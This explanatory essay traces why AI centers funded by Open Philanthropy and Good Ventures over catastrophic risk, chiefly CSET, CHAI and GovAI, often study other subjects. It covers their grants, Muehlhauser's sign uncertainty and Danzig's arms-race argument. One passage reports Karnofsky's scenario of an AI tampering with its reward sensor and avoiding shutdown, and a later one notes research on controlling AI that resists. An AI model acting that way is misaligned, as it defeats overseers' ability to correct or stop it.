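# Why AI research centers funded over existential risk often work on other subjects

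## Who are the donors, what do they fear, and which centers did they pay for?

Since the mid-2010s, a few wealthy donors have paid for university centers and think tanks that study artificial intelligence (AI). These donors think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, perhaps human extinction. Yet many of the centers write mostly about other subjects, such as military uses of AI, competition between the United States and China, limits on chip sales, and harms from AI systems already in use. The main cases are the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at Oxford.

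### The donors

Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple started it in 2011, according to the article *Coefficient Giving* on Kris Yotam's wiki, and formed a partnership with GiveWell, a charity evaluator. That partnership led to a separate grantmaker, which took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and began to operate independently in 2017. Open Philanthropy's staff look for, investigate and recommend grants, and Good Ventures pays for them, so the same grant usually appears in both organizations' public databases. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By then, the couple had given more than $4 billion with its help, according to Coefficient Giving (2025).

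Other donors have begun to use the same grantmaker. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, put their share of the funds at about 15% in 2024. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reported more than $200 million from them in 2025, out of over $1 billion. This makes little difference for the three centers, because most of their grants came earlier, when Open Philanthropy and the Moskovitz and Tuna fortune were close to being a single donor.

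Other donors include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)*, a page on Longterm Wiki, a site that collects grant records, lists $756,000 from him to GovAI in the fund's 2025 round, most of it a matching pledge. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation has supported CSET.

### What they fear

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that never ends. Global catastrophic risk is broader and includes any worldwide harm, even one from which humanity would recover. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions would count even if civilization rebuilt itself within decades. Open Philanthropy classifies its AI grants under the broader category, alongside its work on biosecurity. This matters for judging the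 centers, because a study of how military AI might set off a nuclear crisis could fall outside existential risk and still be well within global catastrophic risk. People often come to worry about existential risk through longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now, but they can also fear a catastrophe in their own lifetime without holding any view about the far future.

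The donor's own term for the AI it worries about is transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, gave the definition: for Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, it is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added a more detailed version, under which any of three developments would do:

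- AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that changes the world on that scale.
- AI that could do, at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages.
- AI-centered technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself became the main driver of such a change.

Because of the last item, the donor's definition included two standard subjects of national security research from the start, though only in an extreme form.

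Readers tended to underestimate how large a change Open Philanthropy meant by "transformative AI". Luke Muehlhauser, the Open Philanthropy officer who investigated the first CSET grant, tried to correct them in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”* (2019) with a chart of six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. He pointed out that, on these measures, the change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than the Black Death or the two world wars. Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years of 2016. He conceded that he relied on many undocumented conversations and that outsiders would find the claim extremely hard to evaluate.

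In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky expected the results of AI to be good on the whole but picked out two dangers that might reach global scale. One is misuse, in which an authoritarian government or a terrorist group gets hold of an enormously powerful technology that AI has helped to develop. The other is accident, in which designers give a system a goal that does not quite match what they want, and a capable enough system pursues it in harmful ways they did not foresee. For example, a system that learns to maximize a reward signal might learn to tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, and to avoid being shut down. He thought a globally catastrophic accident was fairly unlikely but worth attention because the stakes were so high.

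Karnofsky also said that Open Philanthropy would probably leave to others the risk that automation would put people out of work and widen inequality. He expected this harm to come gradually, to fall short of a global catastrophe, and to attract more attention from others. But he thought research on the misuse of surveillance and drones might be a starting point for thinking about the misuse of transformative AI. So a center's work can differ from what the donor fears in more than one way, and a report on AI and employment is further from that fear than a report on military drones.

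### The centers and their grants

CSET is a think tank in Georgetown's school of foreign service in Washington. Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence agencies' research organization, led it at its launch in January 2019. It advises policymakers on the security side of new technologies, especially AI. It had produced more than 120 reports, on subjects including military AI, robotics patents and small data, when The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, reported on its 2021 renewal.

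CHAI consists mainly of computer scientists, with some psychologists and others. Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks, founded it in 2016 with colleagues from Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan. Its central problem is how to build AI systems whose goals match what people want, for instance by having a system infer a person's goals from their behavior. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* records a small supplement for students and postdocs. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a renewal more than twice the size of the launch grant.

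GovAI studies how governments, companies and international bodies should manage AI. An early listing, Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI*, describes it as part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked on superintelligence. GovAI also trains newcomers to the field, and Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* gives this "talent pipeline" equal weight with governance research.

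The table lists the main grants that Open Philanthropy recommended to each center. "General support" means that the recipient may spend the money as it sees fit.

| Center | Date | Amount | Stated purpose | Grant record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSET | January 2019 | $55,000,000 over five years | To launch a think tank on security and emerging technologies | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8,000,000 | General support, particularly for work on security and AI | Good Ventures |
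| CSET | August 2021 | $38,920,000 over three years | General support, particularly for work on security and AI | Open Philanthropy |
| CHAI | August 2016 | $5,555,550 over five years | To launch the center | Open Philanthropy |
| CHAI | November 2019 | $200,000 over two years | Graduate student and postdoc research | Good Ventures |
| CHAI | 2021 | $11,955,246 over five years | More research and student training on potential risks from advanced AI | Good Ventures |
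| GovAI | 2020 | $450,000 | General support, for visits by three researchers | Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI | December 2021 | $2,537,600 | Field-building | Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI | 2023 | $3,000,000 | General support | Good Ventures |
| GovAI | 2024 | $2,500,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI | November 2024 | $1,000,000 in two grants | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI | February 2025 | $2,995,207 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
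| GovAI | February 2025 | $441,613 | Field-building | Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI | June 2025 | $2,800,000 | General support | Good Ventures |

The rows add up to about $101.9 million for CSET, $17.7 million for CHAI and $15.7 million for GovAI. CSET, whose subjects look furthest from the donor's fear, received about three times as much as the other two together. The CHAI total is somewhat low because Open Philanthropy also paid for CHAI's work through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university researchers. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)* lists $705,000 in such funding and mentions two earlier grants. The donor now spends much more. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and field-building, with more than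 $1 billion expected in 2026. In 2019, though, $55 million was a large sum for Open Philanthropy, by its own account.

Sources disagree on the size of CSET's 2021 renewal. The Hoya's article, which CSET carries on its website, gives $42 million, while Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* gives $38.92 million, as Open Philanthropy does. The Hewlett Foundation's grant page *Georgetown University* lists $3 million for CSET's program on AI and cybersecurity, which would bring the total to $41.92 million. That match may be a coincidence, because Hewlett made the award in March 2022, seven months after the renewal, and The Hoya credited the whole $42 million to Open Philanthropy. The donor's figure is safer, and CSET's total exceeds $100 million with either figure.

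### Motive, purpose, framing and agenda

People who complain that a center "works on something else" may mean that any two of four things differ: what the donor hopes for (the motive), what the grant documents commit the center to (the written purpose), the center's public explanation of why its subjects matter (the framing), and the subjects it researches (the agenda).

The written purpose of CHAI's 2021 grant closely matches the donor's motive, since the grant is explicitly for work on potential risks from advanced AI. With the earlier launch grant, Open Philanthropy also wanted to help make AI safety a recognized academic field. It forecast a 50% chance that within two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation, and neither condition depends on which problems the researchers choose.

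At CSET, the grant's written purpose already differed from the donor's motive. According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the funder hoped that well-advised officials would take accidents and arms races more seriously. It paid for policy analysis "at the intersection of national and international security and emerging technologies", a description that would also suit a think tank with no interest in catastrophe.

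The same grant can be framed in different ways. Georgetown University's *Largest US Center on Artificial Intelligence and Policy Comes to Georgetown* promised analysis of what new technologies mean for national security. *Important But Neglected*, in the trade publication Inside Philanthropy, covered the grant as part of a funder's case for addressing catastrophic risks. CSET's research plans were the same in both accounts.

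A center's framing can also differ from its agenda. An analyst who studies why a missile-defense system misidentifies its targets is studying an accident risk, but may well publish the result as a paper on military readiness. Counting how often a center uses the word "extinction" measures its framing and could miss a good deal of relevant research. The count could also overstate a center's work on long-run risks if the center mentions them in its mission statement but its staff work on something else.

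At all three centers, the written purpose of general support leaves most, but not all, of the agenda to the recipient. Tessa Baker, CSET's director of operations, told The Hoya that the donor could trust CSET to pursue the mission set out in the grant agreement, while its director, Dewey Murdick, said that the 2021 money gave his staff "more freedom to explore". Some of a center's subjects may also come from its other donors. In 2016 Russell's group already had about $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust, $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $280,000 from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The Hewlett Foundation's 2024 page on CSET, also titled *Georgetown University*, lists the future of work among the center's subjects, which is close to the topic that Karnofsky had tentatively set aside. But Hewlett's contribution is tiny next to Open Philanthropy's, so it cannot account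 for much of what CSET does.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

Mission drift is an organization's gradual move away from its founding purpose. If drift explains why centers work on other subjects, a center's early plans and publications should be closer to the donor's concern than its later ones, and the donor should be unhappy about the change. An unhappy donor would renew for less, tie money to particular projects, or stop funding the center. CSET allows one check, because Open Philanthropy wrote in 2019 that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. Murdick had replaced him by the time The Hoya reported the 2021 renewal.

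Another possibility is that the centers share the worry but play it down so that officials and academics will take them seriously. If so, staff would express more concern in private than in public. This is the hardest of the four explanations to test, because there is little evidence of private views and because people who never think about extinction would also be silent about it. Staff biographies help a little. Helen Toner, who joined CSET's founding team as director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy, and the donor considered Matheny unusually attentive to risks from new technologies. Most of the other founding staff it named came from intelligence, cybersecurity, law or government consulting. Some of CSET's founders therefore probably shared the donor's concern, but this doesn't show that they concealed it.

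The gap between a donor's fears and a center's research might also be a healthy sign that scholars are following their own judgment, as they are supposed to. But working on a different subject is weak evidence of independence if the donor was glad to fund it. Better evidence would be a center that keeps its funding after publishing conclusions the donor dislikes on a question the donor cares about.

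Or the donor may have chosen this. A funder who fears catastrophe can pay for work it thinks useful whatever motivates the people doing it, much as a hospital can hire a good surgeon who is motivated by the salary. If so, we would expect the donor to have known about the gap and accepted it when making the grant. Dates and documents can settle this more easily than they can settle questions about private beliefs. They can also distinguish a deliberate choice from drift, in which the gap opens only after the award.

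The explanations in the other pairs can more easily both be true. A donor could choose a center because officials will listen to it, and then both the pursuit of legitimacy and the donor's choice would be at work. We would expect steady funding under either independence or the donor's choice, so only a real disagreement between center and donor can distinguish them.

Open Philanthropy explained its reasoning and doubts at length when it launched CHAI and CSET, but its entries for the later CSET grants run to a paragraph or two, so there is much less evidence of its motives in the years when drift would have shown. Staff at the centers also reviewed the launch write-ups before publication. Few donors would publish a serious complaint in a text the recipient had checked, so the absence of complaints is weak evidence that the donor was content. The size and terms of the next grant are better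 evidence.

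## Why would a donor worried about catastrophe pay for work on other subjects?

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, answered this in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), written for a general audience, and *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), written for people who already knew about longtermism. The second post gave his own views, not his employer's. By AI governance he meant the laws, policies, norms and institutions, including those inside companies, that will affect how AI turns out for society. He said that he did not know which policies would make a catastrophe less likely, and that very few people shared his concern. So he looked for work that seemed likely to help anyway, and he mostly found it among people who had other reasons for doing it.

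He opened the 2020 post with a precedent from 1991, when the Soviet Union was breaking up with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force, for which Ash Carter and others wrote a report on how to keep control of the arsenal. Carnegie's president arranged for Carter and his coauthors to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a bill later that year to help former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. By 2013 the resulting program had eliminated 7,616 warheads.

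Muehlhauser offered the story only as an example of how much technology governance can achieve. It supports paying for policy research, but it does little to explain why a center would study subjects other than the one its donor fears. Carter's group studied the danger that worried its funders. Few people doubted that securing loose warheads was a good idea, but Muehlhauser was not sure what he would want a senator to do about AI governance.

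### Intermediate goals and sign uncertainty

An intermediate goal is a nearer aim that someone pursues because they think it will improve the eventual outcome of advanced AI. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, by the research group Rethink Priorities, defines it more exactly as a goal more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. One example would be mandatory safety tests for the most capable AI systems. In global health, a comparable goal would be better malaria vaccines.

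Muehlhauser had trouble finding goals that would clearly help. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk, or it might give the lead to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI development might bring economic growth and calmer politics, or it might leave too little time to make the technology safe. In cases like these, he was unsure whether he could reach the goal and whether reaching it would do good or harm. He called the second doubt "sign uncertainty" because the benefit could be positive or negative.

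He gave an example in a footnote to the 2020 post. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit. Its expected value is (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) = 40 units, so each unit costs $25,000. Now suppose the chance of doing nothing is only 40%, and there is a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. The expected value falls to (0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 100) = 20 units, so each unit costs $50,000, even though the grant is still twice as likely to do good as harm.

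The table continues the calculation for other chances of harm. Muehlhauser gave the rows for 0% and 20%.

| Chance of +100 units | Chance of −100 units | Chance of no effect | Expected value | Cost per unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 0% | 60% | 40 units | $25,000 |
| 40% | 10% | 50% | 30 units | $33,333 |
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 20 units | $50,000 |
| 40% | 30% | 30% | 10 units | $100,000 |
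| 40% | 40% | 20% | 0 units | No expected benefit |

A donor that favors long shots, as this one does, can tolerate a great deal of failure but very little risk of doing harm. Open Philanthropy called its approach "hits-based giving." It expects a few enormous successes to make up for many failures, and it was open to work more than 90% likely to fail. A $1 million grant with a 5% chance of producing 800 units and otherwise no effect is worth 40 units on average, the same as Muehlhauser's harmless grant. Adding a 5% chance of losing 800 units would cancel that value, while in his example the chance of harm would have to reach 40% to do so.

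Muehlhauser added that he encountered sign uncertainty more often in AI governance than in technical alignment work, which aims to make AI systems do what their designers want. His argument for indirect work is therefore stronger for CSET and GovAI than for CHAI.

### What he chose to fund

The 2020 post lists four kinds of work:

- Research on how AI may develop, which capabilities could make it transformative, and which intermediate goals would help. His example was GovAI.
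- Research and advocacy for the few goals he had come to favor, such as better methods for gaining high assurance, meaning well-founded confidence that an advanced AI system will behave as intended.
- Field-building, such as scholarships and career advice for able people who want transformative AI to go well.
- Training and advice for governments and companies, especially on subjects such as technology competition between great powers. His examples were CSET and the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank.

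Only the advocacy requires the donor to have already chosen a policy. Research on goals might show which ones are good. Trained people and better-informed officials might be useful whichever goals turn out to be right, though they could also use their skills to pursue bad ones.

Much of the advice was meant for security officials because of his guesses about who would shape the outcome of AI. In the 2021 post he imagined an "AI crunch time", when people make the decisions that most affect the outcome of transformative AI. If one came before 2100, he thought it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. He expected technology and national security officials in the United States, China and a few other places to make many of the key decisions, along with the leading AI companies and perhaps a few semiconductor firms. Someone who believes this has reason to pay for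 a think tank that those officials read, even if it never mentions extinction.

He also wrote that a few narrow AI systems could be transformative if the United States and Russia used them to automate parts of nuclear command and this led to an accidental nuclear war. He hoped this was very unlikely, and he doubted that it was typical of the risks he would focus on, because grants might do little to prevent it and even a large nuclear war might not much affect the far future. So a study of AI in nuclear command could fall within the donor's concern and still be a low priority.

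### Who did the work

In the 2021 post Muehlhauser named three bottlenecks that had kept Open Philanthropy from spending on AI governance as quickly as it wanted.

He estimated that there were only a few thousand longtermists in the world. He based this on a count of about 6,500 active effective altruists (members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good) and a survey in which 40% of effective altruists put the long-term future first. Fewer still had the skills and interest to work on AI governance.

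He and his colleagues also lacked what he called strategic clarity. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing intermediate goals with other veterans of the field and found very little consensus on which ones would do more good than harm. They did not even agree whether faster or slower AI progress would reduce existential risk.

He also found it hard to pay other people to find out which goals to pursue. It was difficult to design research projects that would clarify this if the researchers were not thinking about the long-term future themselves, mainly because people approach a question differently when they have different outcomes in mind.

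These problems made each other worse. Open Philanthropy had so few longtermists to fund that it had to fund other people. To do that well, it needed to know which goals to pay them to pursue, but the research that might have identified those goals was hard for anyone but longtermists to do.

He said the "vast majority" of the governance grantmaking had supported people who, as far as he knew, were not sympathetic to longtermism and might never have heard of it. In 2020 he had said that much of the future work would concern "more immediate, tractable issues". Grantees did not need any interest in transformative AI, as long as their work had a decent chance of improving its outcome.

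His list of grants fits this. He judged that 22 of its 37 entries from 2015 to 2020 went almost entirely to AI governance, and about half of those 22 went to American organizations that work mainly on security and foreign policy. The claim about the "vast majority" is harder to check because he was reporting his impression of other people's beliefs. It also depends heavily on CSET, whose launch grant must have been a large share of the money.

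### How this differs from disguise

Muehlhauser described a donor that fears catastrophe and center staff, most of whom may not share that fear. Staff who don't share it can't be playing it down, and the donor published its reasons on its website.

He adjusted his language to his readers. In the 2020 post he mentioned longtermism in a footnote and wrote about transformative AI in the main text, because he hoped readers would find that term more concrete. But he stated outright in the footnote that the AI program was part of Open Philanthropy's longtermist giving.

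The timing weakens this evidence. He wrote the 2020 post after that November's presidential election, nearly two years after CSET's launch, so he could have been justifying grants already made. The 2019 grant write-up is better evidence of a deliberate choice, because Open Philanthropy stated then what it hoped a security think tank would do about accidents and arms races.

Some of his advice also comes close to the pursuit of legitimacy. He told longtermists that, since nobody knew which policies to push for, one good option was to build credibility "both deserved and perceived" over many years of service and use it once the right policies became clearer. He did not tell anyone to conceal their views, but a person who followed the advice would spend years on ordinary policy work partly for reasons that colleagues might not know about. That person could work at a center where most of the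 staff have no view about the far future.

### Can the donor tell useful work from irrelevant work?

"A decent chance" of helping is a loose standard. In 2020 Muehlhauser had no concrete list of the goals he favored, because his expectations were still changing as he learned more. A critic could fairly say that almost any research on AI policy would meet that standard.

His complaint about spending is some evidence against this. He said Open Philanthropy had struggled since about 2015 to find enough projects to fund, which would have been easy if any respectable project had qualified. But he also said that annual spending depended on how much staff time was available, so the standard may not have been the only thing limiting it.

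A donor can often tell whether a subject matters without knowing which policy is right. The most capable AI systems need large numbers of advanced chips, so the chip supply chain will matter whether governments should slow AI down, speed it up or only monitor it. In 2021 Muehlhauser named CSET's work on that supply chain as especially informative for his own thinking, along with work by OpenAI and Open Philanthropy on the pace of AI and a book by the economist Robin Hanson. The CSET work is also a counterexample to his third bottleneck, or at least a sign of its limits, because researchers at a security think tank had helped him with a longtermist question.

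Even when a center studies a subject relevant to catastrophe, a donor can be unsure whether the research will help or harm once officials act on it. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, Muehlhauser (2023) explained that he had weakly favored subsidies for semiconductor manufacturing and public funding for AI research, but within a year had come to weakly expect both to do more harm than good, partly because they would probably bring transformative AI sooner. He added that further analysis could change his mind again about subsidies, and he saw pros and cons in export controls, the US limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad. If a center he funded had persuaded Congress to subsidize chip factories in early 2022, he would probably have counted that as a modest success at the time and as a possible mistake a year later.

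When a reader of the 2021 post suggested making sure that people with influence over AI are equipped to make good decisions, Muehlhauser replied that even this goal lacked consensus among longtermists. Some objectors thought it would not matter much, and he implied that others thought it would do harm. Open Philanthropy's case for CSET depended heavily on a similar goal, better-informed officials, so some of the donor's closest allies would have doubted that funding the center was worthwhile.

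Open Philanthropy then paid for a survey to narrow down the goals. In late 2022 Rethink Priorities sent it to 229 people believed to know about longtermist AI governance, and 107 replied. The survey asked how they would feel about funding each of 53 possible goals. The respondents came from the donor's own circle, so their answers could show which goals its allies favored but not which would work.

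In April 2023 Muehlhauser named twelve policies that he tentatively thought would reduce existential risk, including mandatory safety testing and licenses for developing the most capable models. He cautioned that none had received enough scrutiny and that any of them might backfire. Several depend on chips. He wanted the government to track the most advanced chips, require security features on them, and license large clusters of them. He also thought export controls on chipmaking equipment might help preserve a single supply chain that such rules could cover. Research that looked like ordinary security policy in 2020 had become useful to the donor's program, at least in the judgment of the officer who had funded it. By 2025 Open Philanthropy was inviting governance proposals on its program page in six areas, including international governance, law and the policies of leading AI companies.

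### What would count as failure?

A grant to a mainstream center could fail if officials ignored the center's research, the donor learned nothing from it, or the people the center trained left for unrelated jobs. In the worst case, officials would follow the center's advice and make a catastrophe more likely.

A donor who practices hits-based giving expects most grants to fail, so it is hard to learn from a single failure. Davis (2018), writing for Open Philanthropy, said that this approach greatly limits the benefits of focusing on whether grantees have been "accountable". The organization had once assumed that it would publish an in-depth review of each grant's performance, but it later changed how it checked on grants.

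A group of grants is easier to judge than a single grant. Suppose the 22 grants that Muehlhauser counted as almost wholly about governance succeed or fail independently. If each had a 10% chance of a big success, the chance that none succeeded would be 0.9 to the power 22, or about 10%. If each had only a 1% chance, it would be about 80%, roughly eight times as high. In practice the grants are not independent, because one officer chose them based on one view of the future, and they may all fail if that view is wrong.

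The larger difficulty is recognizing success, because nobody can count the AI catastrophes that never happened in the way the Nunn–Lugar program could count dismantled warheads. Muehlhauser thought that even the work he admired had improved the odds by only a very small amount in each case, usually with some doubt about whether it had helped or hurt.

Open Philanthropy now mostly counts work as a success when people use it. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives examples including a cybersecurity benchmark that evaluators use to test AI models before release, and a training program that reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. It also lists CSET for the data on AI investment, semiconductors and governance that it compiles for policymakers, researchers and journalists. This is one of the weaker examples, because Open Philanthropy did not name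 a decision that the data changed. The essay also admits that Open Philanthropy had been slow to see that progress in AI was making technical safety research more worthwhile, and was "playing catch-up". Open Philanthropy could see that mistake because its own view had changed, but a grant to a policy center could go wrong for years without giving it a similar reason to notice.

### From "potential risks" to "navigating"

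Open Philanthropy called its program Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence until October 2025. The old program page listed harmful effects on society in addition to the dangers of misuse and accident that Karnofsky had picked out. In 2025 two of the organization's leaders, Berger and Oehlsen, used a broader label in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. They applied "AI safety and security" to grants going back to 2015, including those made when Muehlhauser was very unsure what to fund. The program's new official name, Navigating Transformative AI, includes neither "risk" nor "safety".

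According to Open Philanthropy's *AI Program Update* (2025), the AI program's old name had led some people to think that the organization opposed AI or technology in general. Open Philanthropy also wanted room to fund work on the benefits of AI, but it said that the vast majority of its grants still aimed to reduce catastrophic risk and that its priorities had not changed. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, with a January 2026 deadline, supports that claim because it still asked for projects that help mitigate catastrophic risks.

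Open Philanthropy wrote a second version of the announcement, *Updating the name of Open Philanthropy's AI program*, for readers of LessWrong, a forum where many people fear that AI will cause human extinction. In it, the organization said it still found extinction through loss of control "scarily plausible". The general announcement did not use the word "extinction", though it did say that many experts think AI could endanger human civilization. The donor was choosing its words to suit its audience, much as its critics suspect the centers of doing. The two versions are consistent, and both were public.

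The donor's change in policy goals matters more for judging the centers than its change of name. In 2020 Muehlhauser could not say whether speeding up AI would help or harm. By 2025 Berger and Oehlsen called it "very important" for democracies to keep their lead in AI over authoritarian countries, and they listed military systems that change too fast for governments to react among the risks that most concerned them. Competition with China and military AI had seemed to separate CSET from its donor, but both were now among the donor's published concerns.

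The donor's tolerance for work on other subjects is limited when it comes to present-day harms. Berger and Oehlsen wrote that they often found proposed regulation of smaller-scale harms too restrictive and were usually skeptical of rules that would not reduce the worst risks. The donor may pay for a study of chip exports because it thinks the subject is relevant to catastrophic risk, but it might regard a campaign for strict rules on everyday AI products as mildly harmful.

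In its 2025 essays, Open Philanthropy also gave a reason for funding decisions that has little to do with a center's subjects. It wrote that policy groups gain or lose influence depending on who funds them, and that right-of-center groups do better with right-of-center funders. Some conservative groups that might do helpful work on AI policy may not be a good fit for Good Ventures for this reason. The list of grantees therefore reflects the donor's identity as well as its judgment of what is useful.

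In 2026 the donor, Coefficient Giving, said that it was now limited mainly by staff time, a different shortage from the ones Muehlhauser had named. It thought transformative AI might arrive within a few years, and it committed $352 million to AI safety, security and field-building in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. It had also become more willing to start organizations itself. Its staff explained in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they identify a critical gap, recruit a founder and help launch the project.

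The grants Coefficient Giving highlighted address its fears much more directly than CSET did in 2019. They include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to resist. This suggests the shortage of people who share the donor's concern has eased, at least in technical work. It doesn't show that the donor has lost interest in mainstream policy centers, because Coefficient Giving picked these examples partly to attract new founders, and the spending total leaves out much of its policy work. In the same update, it announced that it had hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

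## Why does CSET write about national security and competition with China?

Open Philanthropy funded CSET, a think tank aimed at security officials, because it thought those officials could make an AI catastrophe more or less likely. When it announced the launch grant in 2019, it reasoned that if AI kept improving quickly, people would ask governments to act more often, and a large spending decision or a new regulation could greatly change the benefits and risks. Because nobody could yet say which details would matter, Open Philanthropy wanted officials to have good advice when they needed it, without deciding beforehand what that advice should be.

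It thought that people in national security and foreign policy often focused too much on technological superiority, which means having better technology than any rival. It believed that some of the most important risks from advanced AI were accidents and arms races, and that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make them much worse.

### Danzig's argument about superiority

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, had made this argument in *Technology Roulette* (2018), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Danzig accepted that the US military had strong reasons to want better technology than its opponents. Superiority strengthens deterrence, because an enemy that expects to lose is less likely to attack. But deterrence works only by influencing decisions to attack, so it doesn't prevent accidents.

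He expected complex new technologies to produce accidents, sabotage and what he called emergent effects, which appear when the parts of a system interact and can't be found in any one part. His example was the First World War. CSET's Helen Toner told a version of that story in *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), an interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that Open Philanthropy also funds. In her account, once one army began boarding trains for the front, the others had to start too, and the mobilization became very hard to reverse. She added that she had not checked whether this was accurate. Open Philanthropy raised similar concerns about arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes, in which a country attacks early for fear of losing its weapons if it waits.

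Danzig then argued that new military technology almost always spreads soon after it is invented, often to countries that spend less on safety than the United States does. More countries then have more complex systems, which interact in more ways. He compared this to loading more and more bullets into more and more revolvers held to the head of humanity, a passage that Inside Philanthropy quoted in its coverage of the CSET grant. Progress toward superiority should therefore raise the risk of losing control, by an amount he thought nobody could reliably estimate. He also expected little help from keeping "humans in the loop", meaning having a person take part in what the machine does.

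He wanted the military to plan for accidents with some of the energy it spends on planning for attacks, and to design systems that are easier to recover when they fail. He did not conclude that the United States should stop competing. His most demanding recommendation was to help opponents control their own technology through agreed reporting systems, joint contingency plans, norms and treaties, since a virus or an AI system that China released by accident could harm Americans too.

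Open Philanthropy had paid for the report it was relying on. According to its *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk*, an August 2017 grant allowed Danzig to produce the report, and a September 2018 grant of $400,352 paid for him to present its ideas to officials in the United States and abroad. In the CSET write-up, Open Philanthropy disclosed the outreach grant in a footnote but did not mention the earlier one. So the report is better evidence of what Open Philanthropy found persuasive than of what security experts generally believed. But Danzig had run the Navy, so military readers could not easily dismiss him as an outsider.

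### Credible insiders

Open Philanthropy looked for the same advantage in CSET's staff. It asked leaders in defense, intelligence and policymaking about Jason Matheny, the founding director, and concluded that they respected him and considered him well informed. He also sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created in 2018. Before CSET, he had spent years in global health and co-founded New Harvest, which supports research on growing meat without animals. Open Philanthropy believed that he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money, an interest few people with his security credentials would have had.

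CSET was likely to write about China because of who worked there. William Hannas had been the main analyst of Chinese science and technology at the intelligence unit that studies open sources, and Toner had lived in Beijing to study Chinese AI. CSET told its donor that one of its goals was to assess technology around the world, "with particular focus on developments in countries of interest to U.S. policy communities". Its other goals were to write for policymakers and to train people for policy jobs.

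Open Philanthropy also saw risks in funding CSET. CSET's advice might come too early to be useful, because people understood advanced AI so poorly. Like any new organization, it would face problems that nobody had anticipated, and it depended heavily on Matheny. Open Philanthropy also thought that heavy government involvement in AI could be premature and even harmful, and that CSET might bring it about just by drawing attention to AI as a security matter. It accepted that risk because it believed CSET was cautious about regulation too.

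### What CSET chose to study

Toner told Wiblin and Harris about six months after CSET's launch that it took many of its subjects from conversations with officials, many of which were then about competition between the United States and China. CSET had considered working on biotechnology but thought a center at Johns Hopkins was already doing that well. It planned to move on to another technology if AI turned out to matter less than people expected. People who mainly feared an AI catastrophe would be unlikely to make that plan, but it makes sense for people who mainly want to be useful to security officials.

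Wiblin asked whether CSET thought about systems that could learn to reason about almost anything, as humans do. Toner said this was interesting to read about on weekends but not part of her day job, because CSET was trying to help with decisions that officials would face soon. Within months of the grant, CSET had therefore publicly set aside the subject closest to what its donor feared. Open Philanthropy almost certainly knew this, and it renewed its support twice in 2021.

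Toner also had a modest hope for CSET, that people who understood the technology could slightly change decisions officials were going to make anyway. She didn't expect the US government to carry out a grand AI strategy, and she thought it would be risky if it did. Her example of influence on decisions, which she admitted was grandiose, was Robert Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis, when he seems to have thought more than others in the room about the effects on civilians. Her hope was close to the donor's, which was that officials would keep accidents and arms races in mind.

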